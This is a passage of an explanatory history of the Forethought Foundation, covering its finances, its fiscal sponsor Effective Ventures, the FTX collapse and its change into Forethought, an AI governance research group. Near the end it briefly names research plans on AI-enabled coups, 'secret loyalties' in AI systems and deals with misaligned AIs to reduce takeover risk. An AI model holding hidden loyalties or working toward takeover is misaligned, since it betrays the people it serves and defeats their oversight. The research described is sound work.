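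Halstead cites a 2017 survey of AI researchers that implied a chance of about 4% that AI will cause human extinction this century, and forecasts that implied a 0.7% chance that synthetic biology will kill more than 95% of people by 2100. These are 4,000 times and 700 times his best guess for the indirect risk from climate change. Even if that guess is a hundred times too low, the risk from AI would still be 40 times as large, and the risk from synthetic biology 7 times as large. The survey and forecasts are also rough, but they would have to be too high by a similar factor for climate change to be the larger risk.

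## Money, legal host, the FTX collapse and the change to an AI research group

*What We Owe the Future* seems to have been the Foundation's most expensive project. In the year before the book came out, the Foundation spent more than six times what it had spent the previous year, and its account with its host charity ended the year £2 million overdrawn.

### Income and spending

When the foundation launched in 2018, its founders planned to spend between £1.12 million and £1.47 million over the next two years. They budgeted £300,000 for staff and contractors, £170,000 for rent, travel and other running costs, and the remaining £650,000 to £1 million for fellowships, doctoral scholarships and small research grants. They left out large research grants because they expected to recommend those directly to major donors.

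The founders had already raised £450,000. EA Funds, a grant-making programme that CEA then ran, added $64,000 in January 2019. The rest of the money must have come in fairly quickly, because in July 2020 the Foundation still had £1.54 million unspent, more than the founders' fundraising target for the two years.

Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022) gives the Foundation's finances for two years:

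| | Year to June 2021 | Year to June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Balance at start | £1,538,923 | £769,374 |
| Income | £1,552 | £1,103,053 |
| Grants awarded | £258,080 | £851,806 |
| Direct costs | £160,251 | £2,621,385 |
| Support costs | £206,680 | £476,303 |
| Total spending | £625,011 | £3,949,494 |
| Transfers to other funds | £146,090 | none |
| Balance at end | £769,374 | −£2,077,067 |

In the first year the Foundation spent at about the rate its founders had planned, and two-fifths of the money went to grants. In the second year it spent £1,660,504 on marketing, presumably almost all of it for the book. This was about twice what it gave in grants, even though grants had more than tripled. Stipends for the 2022 fellows would account for at most £180,000 of the grants, and it is unclear who received the rest. The two years are not quite comparable, because the second includes spending by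 Effective Ventures' American sister charity, which paid for some of the book's marketing.

A grant agreed after June 2022 cleared the deficit. Effective Ventures did not name the donor, who must have given about £2 million unless other income helped. The only large grant with a known donor is the £278,488 that Open Philanthropy gave in 2023 to support the Foundation's promotion of academic research on global priorities. That is less than a seventh of the deficit, much too small to be the grant that cleared it.

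### A project inside another charity

Effective Ventures was the Foundation's fiscal sponsor, meaning a registered charity that hosts projects that are not legal entities themselves. Donors give to the charity, which sets the money aside for the project, employs its staff and signs its contracts. This spares a small group the work of setting up a charity and keeping its accounts. In return, the project pays a share of the overheads, and the sponsor's trustees have final authority over it.

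The Foundation began inside Effective Ventures when the charity was still called the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), so it did not pick the charity from among possible sponsors. After the charity changed its name in August 2022, "Centre for Effective Altruism" referred only to one of its projects, which also included 80,000 Hours and the Foundation.

The Forethought Foundation had still not become independent by early 2024, when its *Research and Executive Assistant* job notice described it as "a project of Effective Ventures" that was planning to leave. It therefore seems never to have been a separate legal body under its original name and purpose.

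The foundation's successor, Forethought, is a non-profit company based in Oxford, according to its *About us* page as it stood in November 2026. It is unclear when it became a separate company. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024) gives departure dates for several other projects, the latest being 15 November 2024, but none for Forethought, so it probably left after that date.

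### The FTX collapse

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its charitable arm, the FTX Foundation, had been one of Effective Ventures' larger donors and also ran a grant-making programme called the Future Fund. When 80,000 Hours interviewed MacAskill in August 2022, he was director of the Forethought Foundation, a trustee of its host charity and an adviser to the Future Fund.

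The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened a statutory inquiry into Effective Ventures in December 2022. The Commission's report, *Charity Inquiry* (2024), names no trustees but describes two with FTX connections. One was chief executive of the FTX Foundation. The other was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, which fits MacAskill, the Forethought Foundation's director. The board excluded both from its decisions about the bankruptcy, so MacAskill apparently had no say in how Effective Ventures responded.

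The Commission concluded that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently to protect the charity's money. It found no evidence that anyone had acted against the charity's interests or that conflicts over FTX money had gone unmanaged. But it criticised how Effective Ventures had been run. Until October 2022, new trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts of interest. Two trustees also held roles at FTX, so it was not always clear whom they were acting for. The charity had also not consistently followed its own financial policies as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

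Effective Ventures' UK charity paid the FTX estate $4,246,503 (£3,340,021). A spokesperson said this equalled everything the charity received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate* (2024). The UK and US charities together paid $26.8 million.

It is unknown whether any FTX money reached the Forethought Foundation. The FTX Foundation gave the UK charity £1,478,708 in the year to June 2022, but Effective Ventures did not break the sum down by project. A fund for "FTX Projects" took in only £128,093 that year, so most of the money must have gone elsewhere, and the Forethought Foundation is one of several possible recipients.

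FTX probably did not provide the later grant that cleared the deficit. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023) lists four funds still in deficit after the charity had accounted for the settlement, and the Foundation's fund is not one of them. If FTX had provided the £2 million, repaying it would probably have put the fund back in deficit, unless another donor had replaced the money.

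The Foundation continued its work after the collapse. By June 2023 it had promoted the paperback and new translations of *What We Owe the Future* in Sweden, Germany, Spain and Finland, and begun research on the governance of AI. It also ran the joint summer fellowship in Oxford that year. Effective Ventures reported that all the projects affected by the bankruptcy had changed their plans or found other money.

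The break-up of Effective Ventures, its legal host, affected Forethought more directly. In November 2023, two months after MacAskill left the board, the trustees decided to make all of Effective Ventures' projects independent organisations within one to two years and then wind the charity down. They said only that this would best serve its charitable purposes. They did not give the FTX collapse as a reason, though it may have contributed. Effective Ventures' income fell from £62.0 million in the year to June 2023 to £12.1 million in the year to June 2025.

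Whatever the cause, the Foundation could not stay with its legal host. It had to become a legal entity itself, join another one or close, and MacAskill had to decide what kind of organisation was worth the effort.

### The turn to superintelligence

By early 2024 he was more interested in AI than in the Foundation's older programmes, and *AGI and Lock-In* had been an early sign of this. The Foundation was advertising for an assistant to help him study the governance of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the notice, it warned of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up research so much that centuries of progress happen in months or years.

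Most people who worried about this were working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. MacAskill thought that even if they succeeded, humanity would have to quickly make a series of decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as what rights to give digital beings, who should control an automated military, and how to divide the resources of space. He was most interested in how to keep the process of making such decisions sound. He considered this area about as important as alignment and much more neglected.

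MacAskill planned six months of exploratory research and had not decided what it should produce. He might write a book if reaching a wide audience seemed most useful, or policy papers if only a few decision-makers needed to be convinced. He might also start a research institute if enough people could contribute and needed somewhere to work, and if nobody else could start one.

He chose the institute. Forethought started in mid-2024 with four co-founders: MacAskill, Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. Davidson had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote reports on the arrival of advanced AI. The group launched publicly in 2025 with the paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which covers many of the same decisions as the job notice.

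In 2025, MacAskill gave 80,000 Hours three reasons for the change. He had come to take seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He had also seen how much influence early thinking about AI risk had gained. In 2012 and 2013 he had attended seminars for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and thought them "pie-in-the-sky", but he now believed he had been wrong. He also thought the work suited a philosopher, because the questions were large and confused, and many were ethical.

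The first reason was that MacAskill had changed his mind. Some years earlier he had argued that the present was unlikely to be an unusually important time, partly because technology had advanced at a steady rate for a century. He had since been informally comparing that way of reasoning with predictions based on how particular technologies work. He thought those predictions had been more accurate about the spread of COVID-19, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI.

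This track record is weaker evidence than it sounds. MacAskill admitted that he kept no formal score, and the good predictions he had in mind came from certain people in his own community, so he may have remembered the correct predictions better than the wrong ones. His case for AI also rested on direct evidence that does not depend on anyone's track record, such as rapid growth in computing power and the results of tests of AI research skills.

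### What passed to Forethought

The founders describe Forethought as a new team and a new project that continues the Foundation mainly in a legal and administrative sense. They built it out of the old organisation to get operations started, and kept the name because they had considered about 500 others and liked none better.

Effective Ventures instead described these events as a change of focus at an existing project called Forethought. It said the project had historically had a broad focus, did some exploratory research on superintelligence in the year to June 2024, and then made the subject its central focus. The project also recruited new staff, including an executive director. In this account the project did not close, and the Foundation does not seem to have announced a closure. When someone asked at the 2025 launch whether the Foundation was still operating, the founders answered that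 in most relevant senses it was not.

The founders are right about staff and programmes. Forethought's staff page listed 14 people in November 2026, and MacAskill was the only one from the Foundation's original team of four. He was a senior research fellow, and Dalton was director. The fellowship and the Foundation's public presence were gone.

The Foundation and Forethought have overlapping aims, so the connection between them is more than "mainly administrative". The Foundation was researching AI governance before June 2023, and its last known job notice set out much of what became Forethought's research programme. Forethought also still asks a longtermist question: besides avoiding catastrophe, how could humanity reach a future close to the best possible, and what can people do about that now?

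The new group is much narrower in subject than the Foundation was, though. It studies one expected event and its consequences.

The Foundation spread small stipends across many universities, while Forethought employs a small team and publishes largely on its own website. When Forethought launched, its founders wanted to reach specialists in think tanks, companies and government, and preferred not to work directly with policymakers. The group has since taken on more practical work. According to its *Donate* page, it advises staff at leading AI companies, and its head of strategic initiatives has been developing policy proposals against AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to seize power.

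Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) lists plans for 2026, including more work on coups, especially on detecting "secret loyalties" in AI systems. The group also planned work on the character that companies should give their models, the governance of space, and whether people could make deals with misaligned AIs to reduce the risk of a takeover. It planned to build its field through events, grants or visiting fellowships, which would revive a small part of the Foundation's earlier work.

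The change in method has a drawback. The Foundation's fellows wrote theses and journal articles, which examiners and referees checked. In 2026 a commenter on Forethought's page on Manifund, a funding platform, complained that the group's conclusions were stronger than its evidence.

The commenter's best example was a paper on whether AI could speed up its own development. The answer depends on how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. If the number is above 1, AI systems that do the research can make each doubling come faster than the last, and if it is below 1, progress slows. The paper's estimate for computer vision ran from 0.8 to 2.4, which allows for both outcomes, so the objection is fair for that estimate, although most of the range lies above 1. The commenter also asked what independently verifiable result would show that Forethought's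 work was succeeding, and seems to have received no answer.

### Who pays for Forethought

At its launch Forethought had enough money to last until about March 2026, all of it from two wealthy donors whom it did not name. A commenter on the EA Forum asked why it had not named them, given how common conflicts of interest are in AI. The founders answered other questions in the same discussion but do not seem to have answered this one.

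The complaint has some merit. Forethought advises people at AI companies and recommends how companies and governments should act, so readers would want to know if a main donor owned a large share of an AI company. There is no evidence that either main donor does. Forethought could have largely settled the matter by stating whether the donors had financial interests in AI, without naming them.

Forethought's funding has since broadened. In the twelve months to late 2025, it raised $5.2 million from private donors and institutions. One grant came through Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher with a grantmaking budget on Manifund. Nanda wrote that he had not engaged much with Forethought's research and was relying partly on the good opinion of people he respected.

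Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has evaluated Forethought and recommends it to other donors, but does not fund it with money from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of its grants. Forethought's director wrote in *Forethought has room for more funding* that the group did not fit Good Ventures' current preferences, and that he could not comment on the reasons. Longview has also endorsed Forethought. These endorsements come from a small circle. Longview was an Effective Ventures project until February 2024, and Zach Freitas-Groff, who wrote a testimonial for Forethought as a grant-maker at Longview, is a former fellow of the Foundation.

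For 2026, Forethought set a basic budget of $4.1 million for about 13 full-time staff and a larger one of $5.1 million for about 16. The basic budget is roughly £3 million, about five times what the Foundation spent in the year to June 2021. Forethought's existing money would cover the basic budget until mid-December 2026, and it was asking for another $3.9 million to expand and keep going until June 2027.
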